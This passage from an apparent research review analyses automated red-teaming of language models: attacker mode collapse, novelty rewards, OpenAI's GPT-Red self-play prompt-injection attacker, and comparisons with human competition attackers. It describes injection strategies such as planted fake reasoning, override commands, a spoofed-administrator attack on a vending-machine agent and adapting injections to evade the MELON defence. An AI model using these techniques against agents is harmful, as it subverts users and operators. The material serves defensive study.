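If two of the 16 succeed, they score about 2.6 each and the failures about −0.4. Training then makes the two successes more likely and the failures less likely, including any failure that was a clumsy first try at a good new idea. If all 16 succeed with the same trick, every score is zero, so training does not push the attacker model toward a second trick.

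Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2022. That year, Perez and colleagues penalised their attacker model for moving too far from the original model, but at one setting 78 per cent of its test cases still contained the same word, according to *SEMA-Auto* (2026).

Tava measured the effect in three training runs with newer models. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and the defender trained on the attacks that beat it. By the end, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58 to 85 per cent of the test goals, up from 4 per cent or less. The average distance between attacks on the same goal, measured with text embeddings, fell by 37 to 39 per cent. Part of this fall came from attacks becoming longer, but among attacks of similar length the distance still fell by 28 to 32 per cent. Fictional and hypothetical scenarios made up 14 per cent of successful attacks in the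 first three updates and 63 per cent in the last three. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, so an early check would have missed the narrowing.

A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. Attacks lost variety sooner against a defender that never changed than against one that learned. This is evidence against the explanation that the defender learned to refuse most kinds of attack and left the attacker with few that worked.

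| Version | Loss of variety after 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender also trains | 11% | 45% |
| Defender never changes | 50% | 48% |
| Defender trains, attacker learns at half speed | 0.5% | 30% |

At the first update, successful attacks were already more similar to each other than attacks in general were, which fits the idea that rewarding only success causes the narrowing. Tava ran each version only once and never tried a different reward, so this cause is likely but unproven.

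Developers can easily overlook mode collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that each output still scores well on its own, and that the loss of variety appears only when someone measures the whole set.

### Adding a reward for novelty

The usual remedy is to reward success plus a weighted amount of novelty. For the three attacks above, this could be

score = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ + λ × (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²)

Here pᵢ is the share of attempts that use attack i, sᵢ is its success rate, and λ is the weight on novelty. The term in brackets is the chance that two attempts chosen at random use different attacks. The table shows the highest-scoring mix for several values of λ.

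| Weight λ | A | B | C | Average success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 8% | 8% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 17% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

When the novelty term's weight is 0.15 or less, it has no effect and the attacker always uses A. At 0.6, the attacker uses B and C in half its attempts, and its success rate falls by 15 points. A developer who reported only the success rate would think the second attacker was worse, even though it gives the target more to learn from.

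In real training, nobody knows the success rates in advance, so developers have to find the weight by experiment. *SEMA-Auto* reports that in AdvGRPO, a system that trains attackers and defenders together, the attacker's prompts collapsed, and that its developers struggled to tune a penalty against this without weakening the attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which introduces AdvGRPO, also scores how well each prompt follows an assigned attack strategy. Assigning different strategies is another way to get variety, but somebody has to think of them first.

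Padmakumar and colleagues had mixed results when they rewarded an attacker model for novelty. In one setting the model produced more varied attacks and did better on new goals, but in another the training collapsed and the model became nearly useless. The reward measured how far each attack was from a fixed set of attacks by the untrained model, so an attacker could earn it by repeating one attack unlike any in the set.

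*Stable-GFlowNet* instead trains the attacker to write each attack with probability proportional to its reward, which leaves no weight to tune. In the example, A would get 43 per cent of attempts, and B and C would get 29 per cent each. But the rule applies to individual texts, so if strategy A had ten times as many effective wordings as B, it would still take up most of the output.

### Different words, same strategy

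The numerical example assumes that the program can distinguish A, B and C. But many programs measure novelty by comparing texts, and an attacker can word A in many ways. If every new wording counts as fully novel, rewording A scores 0.9 + λ, which beats any mix of strategies at every weight.

He et al. describe this happening in RL-Hammer, an attacker for prompt injection. Its developers had tried rewarding it for varying its wording and for increasing the distance between its texts. The attacker earned these rewards by changing capitalization, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start, while its strategy stayed the same. Comparing whole texts is unreliable partly because details such as names and account numbers strongly affect the result. Two injections about different tasks can look unrelated even if both falsely state that the user's request is already complete.

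Tava's follow-up found a similar problem. Late in the run where the defender was also training, 83 to 88 per cent of the attacker's training attacks began with the same four words. Comparing three-word sequences barely showed the change, because attacks on the same goal had shared few such sequences from the start. The distance between points did show it, but Tava used that distance only as a measurement. RL-Hammer's results suggest that it becomes less reliable once an attacker is rewarded for increasing it.

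To test whether a more successful attacker produces better training data, He and colleagues compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, another trained attacker. Against the Qwen3-4B model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 per cent of 560 training tasks, compared with 33 per cent for RL-Hammer. They then trained agents on each attacker's successful attacks, either by copying correct behaviour or by reinforcement learning, and tested the agents against three unfamiliar attacks. The table shows the share of 40 test tasks on which the most effective of the three attacks succeeded, so a lower figure means a safer agent.

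| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |

PISmith's attacks gave worse protection in three of the four comparisons. But each test task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so three of the differences amount to one or two tasks, and only the fourth, at 20 points, is large. That gap shows that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better training data, but not that it usually makes the data worse.

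PIPETTE, their own attacker, earns its novelty reward for new strategies instead of new wording. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task. A program condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. When the attacker writes something new, another model grades how fully the dictionary explains it, which gives a score E between 0 and 1. The reward is

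novelty reward = success × (1 − E)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so a failed attack earns nothing, however unusual it is. A reworded version of a known strategy earns almost nothing because E is close to 1. The researchers rebuild the dictionary at intervals to keep the attacker from finding one strategy it lacks and using that strategy repeatedly.

The dictionary built from RL-Hammer's attacks explained attacks from a published method, which imitates the formatting of a conversation, with an average score of about 0.20 on one target model and 0.35 on the other. PIPETTE's dictionary scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same attacks. This is good evidence that PIPETTE's attacks are more varied, though a language model judged what counted as an explanation, and the comparison attacks were themselves synthetic. The test doesn't show how many real adversaries' attacks PIPETTE's strategies would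 cover.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red mainly to find prompt injections. It started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. The method is self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. Wallace and colleagues describe each round as follows:

1. The system picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, some files and a defender.
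2. It picks a place for the attack, usually the result of a tool call such as a web search, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. The attacker also gets some context, typically the user's latest message.
3. The attacker writes a draft and tries it on the defender, often several times. It can see how the defender responds and revise the draft before submitting a final version.
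4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The system inserts the attack in its assigned place, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

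The validity check in step 4 stops the attacker from changing anything a real adversary couldn't reach. For instance, it may require a fake search result to have the same format as a real one. The defender's reward depends on completing the user's task because a defender that stopped work at the first suspicious sentence would be safe but useless.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that using a varied group of defenders, especially ones that resisted different attacks, encouraged it to look for each model's own weakness. Suppose there are three defenders, each vulnerable to a different attack 90 per cent of the time and to the other two 10 per cent of the time. An attacker that always uses the same one of these attacks succeeds on 37 per cent of attempts, while one that tests the defender before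 choosing can reach 90 per cent. The attacker therefore benefits from varying its attacks even without a novelty term in its reward.

The evidence for this is thin for such a large project. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often worked less well on those models, which shows that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders. The test didn't measure how many strategies the attacker used, and the researchers judged its overall variety by reading examples. The defenders were also OpenAI's own models, which may share weaknesses that other companies' models lack, and may lack weaknesses that those models have.

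Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker alone. It became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against others, and was more prone to mode collapse. This agrees with Tava's finding that the variety of attacks fell sooner against a fixed defender. In Tava's experiment, though, a defender that was also learning only delayed the fall, so the variety of defenders may matter more than whether they learn.

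For jailbreaks, the attacker's reward rises the closer the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. One filter rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation or similar change, because the answer would tell the user nothing new. A second filter rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. If the second filter is strict, it could exclude real attacks such as ciphers and the long templates that people share.

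### What the threat model excludes

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows and can do. GPT-Red's lets the attacker change one tool result, or a small set of files without special privileges, in a place that the system chooses. This matches an outsider who controls a single web page or sends a single email, and it excludes several attacks that a real adversary could try:

- splitting an instruction between two sources, such as an email and a calendar entry, so that neither looks suspicious alone
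- choosing the channel, for example by finding out which of a company's tools has the weakest checks
- changing a privileged file, such as the one that holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent, after breaking into the computer by other means

In other ways the attacker model has more help than most real attackers. It usually sees the user's latest message and can test drafts on the actual defender, and it often receives the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. Someone who hides an instruction on a public web page has none of these advantages.

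The goals also differ. Wallace and colleagues give examples such as stealing private data, running untrusted code and deleting directories. Few of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web clearly had such aims. OpenAI has good reason to focus on the more damaging goals, but a defender trained on attacks with those goals may get little practice at ignoring a hidden product recommendation.

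GPT-Red's style changed as the defenders improved. Early in training it wrote blunt commands to ignore previous instructions, much like the overrides that made up nearly all of Khodayari's collection. Later it imitated the defender's own reasoning so that the defender would treat the attacker's plan as its own. A set of attacks taken only from the end of training could therefore be far more elaborate than those on the web and include few simple overrides. That would matter little for models that already resist simple overrides, but a developer training a weaker model would need to keep the early attacks too.

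Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. They also say GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks.

### General-purpose attackers and other languages

An attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain words would partly solve the problem of missing goals. Padmakumar and colleagues tried to build one from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a list of yes-or-no questions for the judge. They then trained the attacker on more than 36,000 combinations of goals, examples and disguises.

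On the 15 training goals, the average success rate per attack rose from 34 per cent before training to 85 per cent. On the six new goals it rose only from 21 to 29 per cent, although a version trained against a different target reached 38. Most of the training goals involved offensive language, while the new ones involved code, such as malware or imports of nonexistent software packages. The judges also differed, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the gains from training seem to have carried over only partly to unfamiliar harms.

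The variety in the attacks also came largely from the larger model. The attacker tended to use whatever disguise its instructions suggested, and its successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained version. A disguise the larger model didn't suggest would probably be missing from the results.

Most of this research is in English. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) calls for more work in other languages and cites a study that covered English, Spanish and Hindi. It also describes JailBench, a Chinese test set that revealed weaknesses that English-centred sets had missed. OpenAI's training environments for chat-based injections include a broader mix of languages than earlier datasets, but Wallace and colleagues don't report results by language.

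Padmakumar and colleagues didn't train or test their attacker specifically for other languages. It sometimes switched languages anyway, because that was among the suggested disguises. Translating an English attack is easy to automate, but it won't produce tricks that depend on the language itself, such as the requests in classical Chinese that Sangfor's customers encountered. The judge also has to work in the attack's language, or it will miss successful attacks and training will steer the attacker back to English.

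## What human and automated attackers each find

Programs have been stronger attackers than people in some fields and weaker in others. Simple programs fool image classifiers far more effectively than any person can. *The Attacker Moves Second* recounts that researchers tried to repeat that success with language models, but their programs were slow and expensive, and experts working by trial and error routinely beat them. By July 2026, OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red was beating human competitors on at least one set of tasks.

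A success rate doesn't show whether human and automated attackers find the same weaknesses. Using both adds little if they break the same scenarios with the same trick, but a developer needs both if each misses what the other finds. Most comparisons so far only count successes, so there is less evidence about the kinds of attack each finds.

### People against filters trained on synthetic attacks

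None of the people who attacked the filters that Sharma and colleagues had trained largely on model-written examples found one method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. This is a demanding test, since an attacker who needs help with one dangerous step doesn't need a method that works on all ten. The attackers were all people, so the result doesn't show whether a program would have found something they missed.

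Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, reports that participants in a larger contest made 1.8 million attempts to induce 44 harmful behaviours in 22 models between 8 March and 6 April 2025. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4 per cent, succeeded. NIST explains that such contests are worth holding because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to particular targets, which a fixed test can't do.

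### Search and people on the same scenarios

For *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, testing automated and human attackers on some of the same tasks. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt or train the model on known attacks. Others use a separate filter, or a check that relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed list of attacks or a generic attack program. The researchers instead used adaptive attacks, designed or adjusted for each defence, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

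One of their programs, the search attack, keeps a pool of candidate injections. At each step it gives a language model some of these, along with the target's responses, and the model writes new versions. A second model scores the results from 1 to 10 so that the program can pick out near misses worth developing. The table shows the percentage of 80 simulated agent tasks on which the search attack and a fixed injection template each succeeded.

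| Model and defence | Fixed template | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 5% | 96% |

The search attack could query the target up to 800 times per task, so part of its advantage comes from having more tries. But it rarely needed that many, and the median successful search against GPT-5 Mini without a defence took 58 queries. A developer who tested GPT-5 Mini only with the template would have concluded that it couldn't be redirected.

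The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common, each combining an agent's task, a model and a defence.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Search attack | 69% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All participants together | 100% |

Only three people tried every scenario. The best broke about two more scenarios than the program did, and the other two broke fewer. The 100 per cent figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. If 300 people each have a 1 per cent chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of them will succeed 95 per cent of the time.

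The search attack ran only once per scenario. The researchers saw large differences between runs and expect that repeating the attack would raise its success rate considerably. If each run had an independent 69 per cent chance of breaking each scenario, three runs would break 97 per cent of them. The true gain would probably be smaller, because a scenario that the attack fails to break once is likely to be harder than average.

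Averaging over participants would create the opposite problem. Many entries in an open contest come from beginners or from people who submit the same prompt repeatedly, so an average understates what a skilled attacker can do. The number of attempts isn't a fair measure of effort either, because a program can make thousands of attempts while a person thinks about one. Participants also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

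The search attack received each filter's verdict and confidence score, while the human participants didn't know that a defence might be present. This makes the participants' results more impressive, but it also means they weren't deliberately attacking the defence.

The success rates for individual defences show that the organisers had little control over human effort. Participants attacked the same task with and without each defence. The table shows the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

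| Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (special markers around text) | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Attackers appear to have done better against three of the defences than against the undefended model. Extra markers might conceivably confuse a model, but a filter that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to make the model behind it easier to redirect. More likely, better attackers happened to work on the defended versions, or participants reused injections that had already succeeded on the undefended one. MELON's low figure could also be partly due to who attacked it.

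The search attack tried encodings, misspellings, several languages, different file formats and fake system logs. From a quick look at its output, the researchers saw no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. The attack was good at finding a known trick that suited a particular target.

The search attack works better with a description of the defence, as its results against MELON show. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and flags an injection if the agent takes the same action both times. Without a description of MELON, the search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time against one model. When the researchers supplied one, the attack quickly found injections that applied only when the agent wasn't summarising, and it succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Human attackers produced 69 successful injections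 against MELON without knowing that it was there.

### How people attack when the prize is large

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition held in late 2025. To succeed, an injection usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 per cent of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

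The overall rate is low partly because people did not submit every attempt. They could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted only 67,634 of their attempts, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded. The official rate divides successes by all attempts, so it counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure. That makes sense for estimating how often a single attempt succeeds, but it understates how well participants could recognise a working attack.

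Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable to sustained attack, because successes should have levelled off if participants had been running out of weaknesses to exploit. But they removed only exact duplicates, so an injection with one word changed counted as a new success, and the steady rise could come from people rewording attacks that already worked. For several models, successes rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective template that participants then reused.

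A few people found most of the attack templates that worked widely. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios, and four of these groups each came entirely from one person. Without those four people, the collection could have lacked these templates. The gaps in a set of human red-team attacks can therefore depend on who took part.

To test whether attacks transfer between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful injections on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that work on weak models are therefore a poor test of a strong model, although they are easier to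 collect.

Persistent attackers also succeed more often. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, "very strong" attacks in a separate Gray Swan benchmark broke Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would be 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with 100. The much lower observed rate at 100 suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others, and that repeating similar attacks does little against the hard ones. The one-attempt rate is about nine times the 0.5 per cent from the public competition, which included beginners and first drafts.

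### GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios

OpenAI used scenarios from the same competition to compare people with GPT-Red, the attacker it had trained against a changing group of its own models. None of these scenarios or goals had appeared in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84 per cent of scenarios, while people succeeded on 13 per cent.

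That human figure is surprisingly low. In the original competition, participants found at least one working attack for 35.1 per cent of the behaviours they tried on Opus 4.5, and for a larger share on every other model. So 13 per cent can hardly be the share of scenarios in which anybody succeeded. It is more likely an average over individual human attacks, since the Wallace and colleagues paper calls the measure an average attack success rate. In that case, the comparison with *The Attacker Moves Second* looks like this:

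| Comparison | What the human figure counts | People | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search attack, October 2025 | Scenarios that anyone broke | 100% | 69% |
| Search attack, October 2025 | Scenarios that the best individual broke | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-Red, July 2026 | Probably the average human attack | 13% | 84% |

The apparent reversal between 2025 and 2026 is therefore partly due to a change in what the researchers counted. The first row favours people because it pools everyone's efforts. The last row uses the human average, which favours GPT-Red if that average includes weaker competitors. A fairer test would compare GPT-Red with the best participants, or with everyone together, under the same limit on attempts.

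Practice against the target also made a large difference. GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them before submitting one. Without that access, GPT-5.5, an ordinary model that OpenAI had prompted to attack, did about as well as the human participants. It did much better when it could practise, and GPT-Red did better still. Participants could practise too, but they divided their time among 13 models with hidden names. GPT-5.1 was available only in the competition's last wave, and participants made fewer attempts against it than against the other models.

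GPT-Red's advantage is still too large to dismiss. Its attacks succeeded on most scenarios that OpenAI had not designed for it, and it could repeat the exercise for every new model with far less effort than organising a competition takes. On a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks, so training had evidently taught GPT-Red something that more attempts alone didn't supply.

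OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation. It then got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The successful attack used false information to make a message look as if it came from an administrator. This shows that GPT-Red's attacks can work outside a benchmark, although people chose the target and the three goals and described the system to it.

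### GPT-5.6 and the stored human attacks

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The automatic judge recorded one successful attack, but a person who checked it found a grading error.

The other tests were harder.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
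| Stored human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's setting | Below 4% |
| Attacks, datasets and domains held out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

For the last row, the researchers set aside GPT-Red's strongest attacks, whole datasets, and everything that involved coding agents. Some of these failures may come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors, which the researchers say can keep any model from a perfect score. Still, the stored human attacks were the easiest of these tests, and a developer who tested only against them would have thought the problem was solved.

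TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in content that agents process succeeded against the three versions of GPT-5.6 at rates of 3.77 per cent (Sol), 3.32 per cent (Terra) and 2.94 per cent (Luna). Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. GPT-Red made all these attacks, so the rates measure how well GPT-5.6 resists the kind of attacker it trained against. The rates also don't account for the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, which would probably stop some of the attacks.

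A score of zero on stored attacks is weak evidence that people can't break GPT-5.6. People wrote those attacks for older models, most of which were easier to break. In the 2025 data, the injections that worked on Qwen3 VL had a success rate of zero against Opus 4.5, yet people who attacked Opus 4.5 directly broke 13 of 37 behaviours.

Reasoning may also have helped GPT-5.6. The competition ran most models with extended reasoning off, to be fair to models that lacked it, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with a high level of reasoning. The most successful human strategy was to plant text that looks like the model's own reasoning, and Dziemian and colleagues didn't know whether it would work as well on models that reason first. When they reran attacks on Kimi K2, 30 per cent succeeded with reasoning and 35 per cent without.

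Beam, an open-weight model that the company Reflection released in November 2026, shows a similar gap between fixed and persistent attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a fixed injection template succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time on one set of agent tasks and 3.6 per cent on another. Adding a short warning to the agent's instructions lowered these rates to 0.3 per cent and zero. Reflection also had Gray Swan test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few of Shade's prompt injections succeeded, but in most scenarios it eventually found one that worked.

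The best check on GPT-5.6 would be to let people attack it directly, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no results from human attacks on it in either the later competition rounds or the public bounty. More recently, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. That benchmark allows comparison between models, but a record score doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attacks the benchmark lacks.

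### Blind spots on each side

Human and automated attackers share some of their most effective attacks. Participants used fake reasoning in 13,878 attempts in late 2025, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red learned the same strategy in training, and an early version of the strategy succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 when delivered through the chat. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent of them. A defender can therefore learn from synthetic examples to resist at least one important kind of human attack.

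Some of this overlap is by design. Gray Swan trained Shade partly on techniques that people had used in its competitions, and language models were trained on much of what people have written about jailbreaks. An attacker built this way will tend to cover what people have already tried and published, so its overlap with older human attacks is weak evidence that it would also find what people will try next.

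The clearest case of people succeeding where a program failed is the search attack. On the 29 shared scenarios, people broke all 20 that the program broke and the other nine as well. But the researchers compared results by scenario, not by kind of attack. On those nine, the program may have tried the right strategy but worded it badly or stopped too early. To show that the program has a blind spot, someone would have to check whether the human attacks that worked on those nine were of a kind it never produced.

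The competition couldn't show whether people would think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, because the organisers had already decided where the injection would go and which harmful action it should cause. Neither side could look for a neglected channel, combine two documents or choose a more damaging goal. The results therefore don't reflect a person's skill at these things or GPT-Red's inability to do them.

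Human attackers have limitations that a program doesn't share. GPT-Red can write code to generate and test variations, and in one exercise it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. A person could do the same, but many would lose patience or move on to a scenario with an easier prize. Competitors also reuse templates that work because doing so helps them win, but this leaves other vulnerabilities unexplored. Their 8,648 successes are therefore a poor guide to how many separate vulnerabilities they found.

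More time, more skilled participants and better prizes might help people find many of the attacks they missed on GPT-5.1. More computing would help GPT-Red search its existing scenarios, but people would still have to add any channels those scenarios lack.

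## How to estimate what a synthetic attack set misses

Developers can use the datasets and logs they already have to estimate how much a synthetic attack set misses, even though they can't list every missing attack. Each estimation method needs different data and can badly underestimate the gap.

### Holding out whole sources

Most developers test a detector by cross-validation. They shuffle all their examples, split them into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Every part contains examples from every source, so the detector is never tested on an unfamiliar source. To test that, a developer can train it on all the sources but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each source.

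*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two tests on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, nearly half of them attacks. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The table shows each detector's AUC.

| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | Source held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
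| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC about 8 to 17 points higher than the other method, where a point is 0.01. (Fomin reports a largest gap of 16.5 points, but the two AUCs for that model differ by 16.9.) The chance that the Llama detector scored a random attack as less suspicious than a random harmless prompt was 0.4 per cent under ordinary cross-validation and 8.8 per cent under the other method.

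Results also varied widely between datasets. The Llama detector caught 91 per cent of AdvBench and 43 per cent of HarmBench when each was the unfamiliar source, although both consist mainly of direct harmful requests. It caught 99 per cent of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool results, while the detector based on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A good score on one unfamiliar source is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on another.

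Part of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin calculated it. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so Fomin had to pool the scores from all the held-out tests. Each test used a different classifier, and the best threshold varied widely between them, so the same score could mean different things in different tests. But a developer who sets one threshold and then faces attacks from a new source has much the same problem.

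### How a detector learns the style of a dataset

Suppose a generator writes every attack as two paragraphs, and all the harmless examples are short forum posts. A detector could separate them perfectly by length, so training would not push it to learn anything else about the attacks. It would then miss an attack written as a short post.

Fomin found that the 18 datasets were easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for always guessing the largest dataset. In the 11 datasets where every prompt has the same label, a detector can classify prompts correctly just by recognising their source.

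High accuracy at naming the source doesn't prove that an attack detector uses the same cues. To test that, Fomin retrained the detector with each dataset left out and calculated, for each feature,

retention = minᵢ (weight without dataset i / weight with all datasets)

A feature that is useful across datasets keeps its weight when one of them is left out, so its retention is close to 1. Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if leaving out a single dataset halves its weight or changes its sign. By this measure, 28 per cent of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on the Llama model and 44 per cent on Gemma. The retention cut-off of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it to 0.3 or 0.7 gives shares as low as 14 or as high as 56 per cent.

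Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama version of the detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

Attacks built from templates show the same problem more clearly. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained a detector on prompts that shared templates. The detector scored 100 per cent on a random tenth of the data, but its accuracy was 75.5 per cent on a test made up mostly of three attack types withheld from training.

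Not every detector loses accuracy this way. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, the detector still caught an average of 99.98 per cent of the missing family's attacks, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, which may make the missing one easier to recognise from the other three. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the training ones, so the detector could have done well partly by recognising that pool's style and flagging everything else. A stricter test would also take its harmless prompts from a source not used in training.

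The result also depends on how similar the remaining sources are to the one held out. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71 to 45 per cent, so each had been a partial substitute for the other. A developer whose five generators all use the same language model should therefore try holding out all five at once, leaving only attacks from other sources.

The held-out source must also not influence any other decision about the detector. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) kept its unfamiliar datasets out of feature design, model selection and threshold tuning as well as training. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets and fixes a single threshold.

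For a synthetic set, the most direct version of this test is to train the detector only on generated attacks and hold out all the real ones for testing. This measures how well the detector detects real attacks, but it doesn't show which kinds the generator failed to produce.

### Matching logged attacks to synthetic kinds

A developer with a log of real attacks can estimate coverage directly. They fix a list of kinds of attack and a rule for assigning attacks to them, then apply that rule to both the log and the synthetic set. A logged attack counts as matched if its kind's share of the synthetic set passes the threshold in the coverage formula.

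Suppose 900 of 1,000 logged attacks have a match. Estimated coverage is 90 per cent, but another 1,000 attacks would give a slightly different figure. A common way to calculate the margin of error is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the matched share (0.9), n is the number of attacks (1,000), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, which runs from 88.0 to 91.7 per cent.

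The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, but logged attacks rarely are. If the 1,000 attacks were really 50 campaigns of 20 near-identical messages, and 45 campaigns had a match, the sensible sample size would be 50. The estimate would still be 90 per cent, but the interval would widen to 78.6 to 95.7 per cent.

Mistakes in matching can distort the coverage estimate more than chance does. Suppose the labeller recognises every true match but also wrongly matches one in five of the attacks that the synthetic set lacks. If measured coverage is 90 per cent, true coverage is then 87.5 per cent, because 87.5 plus a fifth of the remaining 12.5 is 90. The true figure lies outside the original interval, and a larger log would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The developer can check for this by having a second person label a sample of the attacks without seeing the first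 person's labels.

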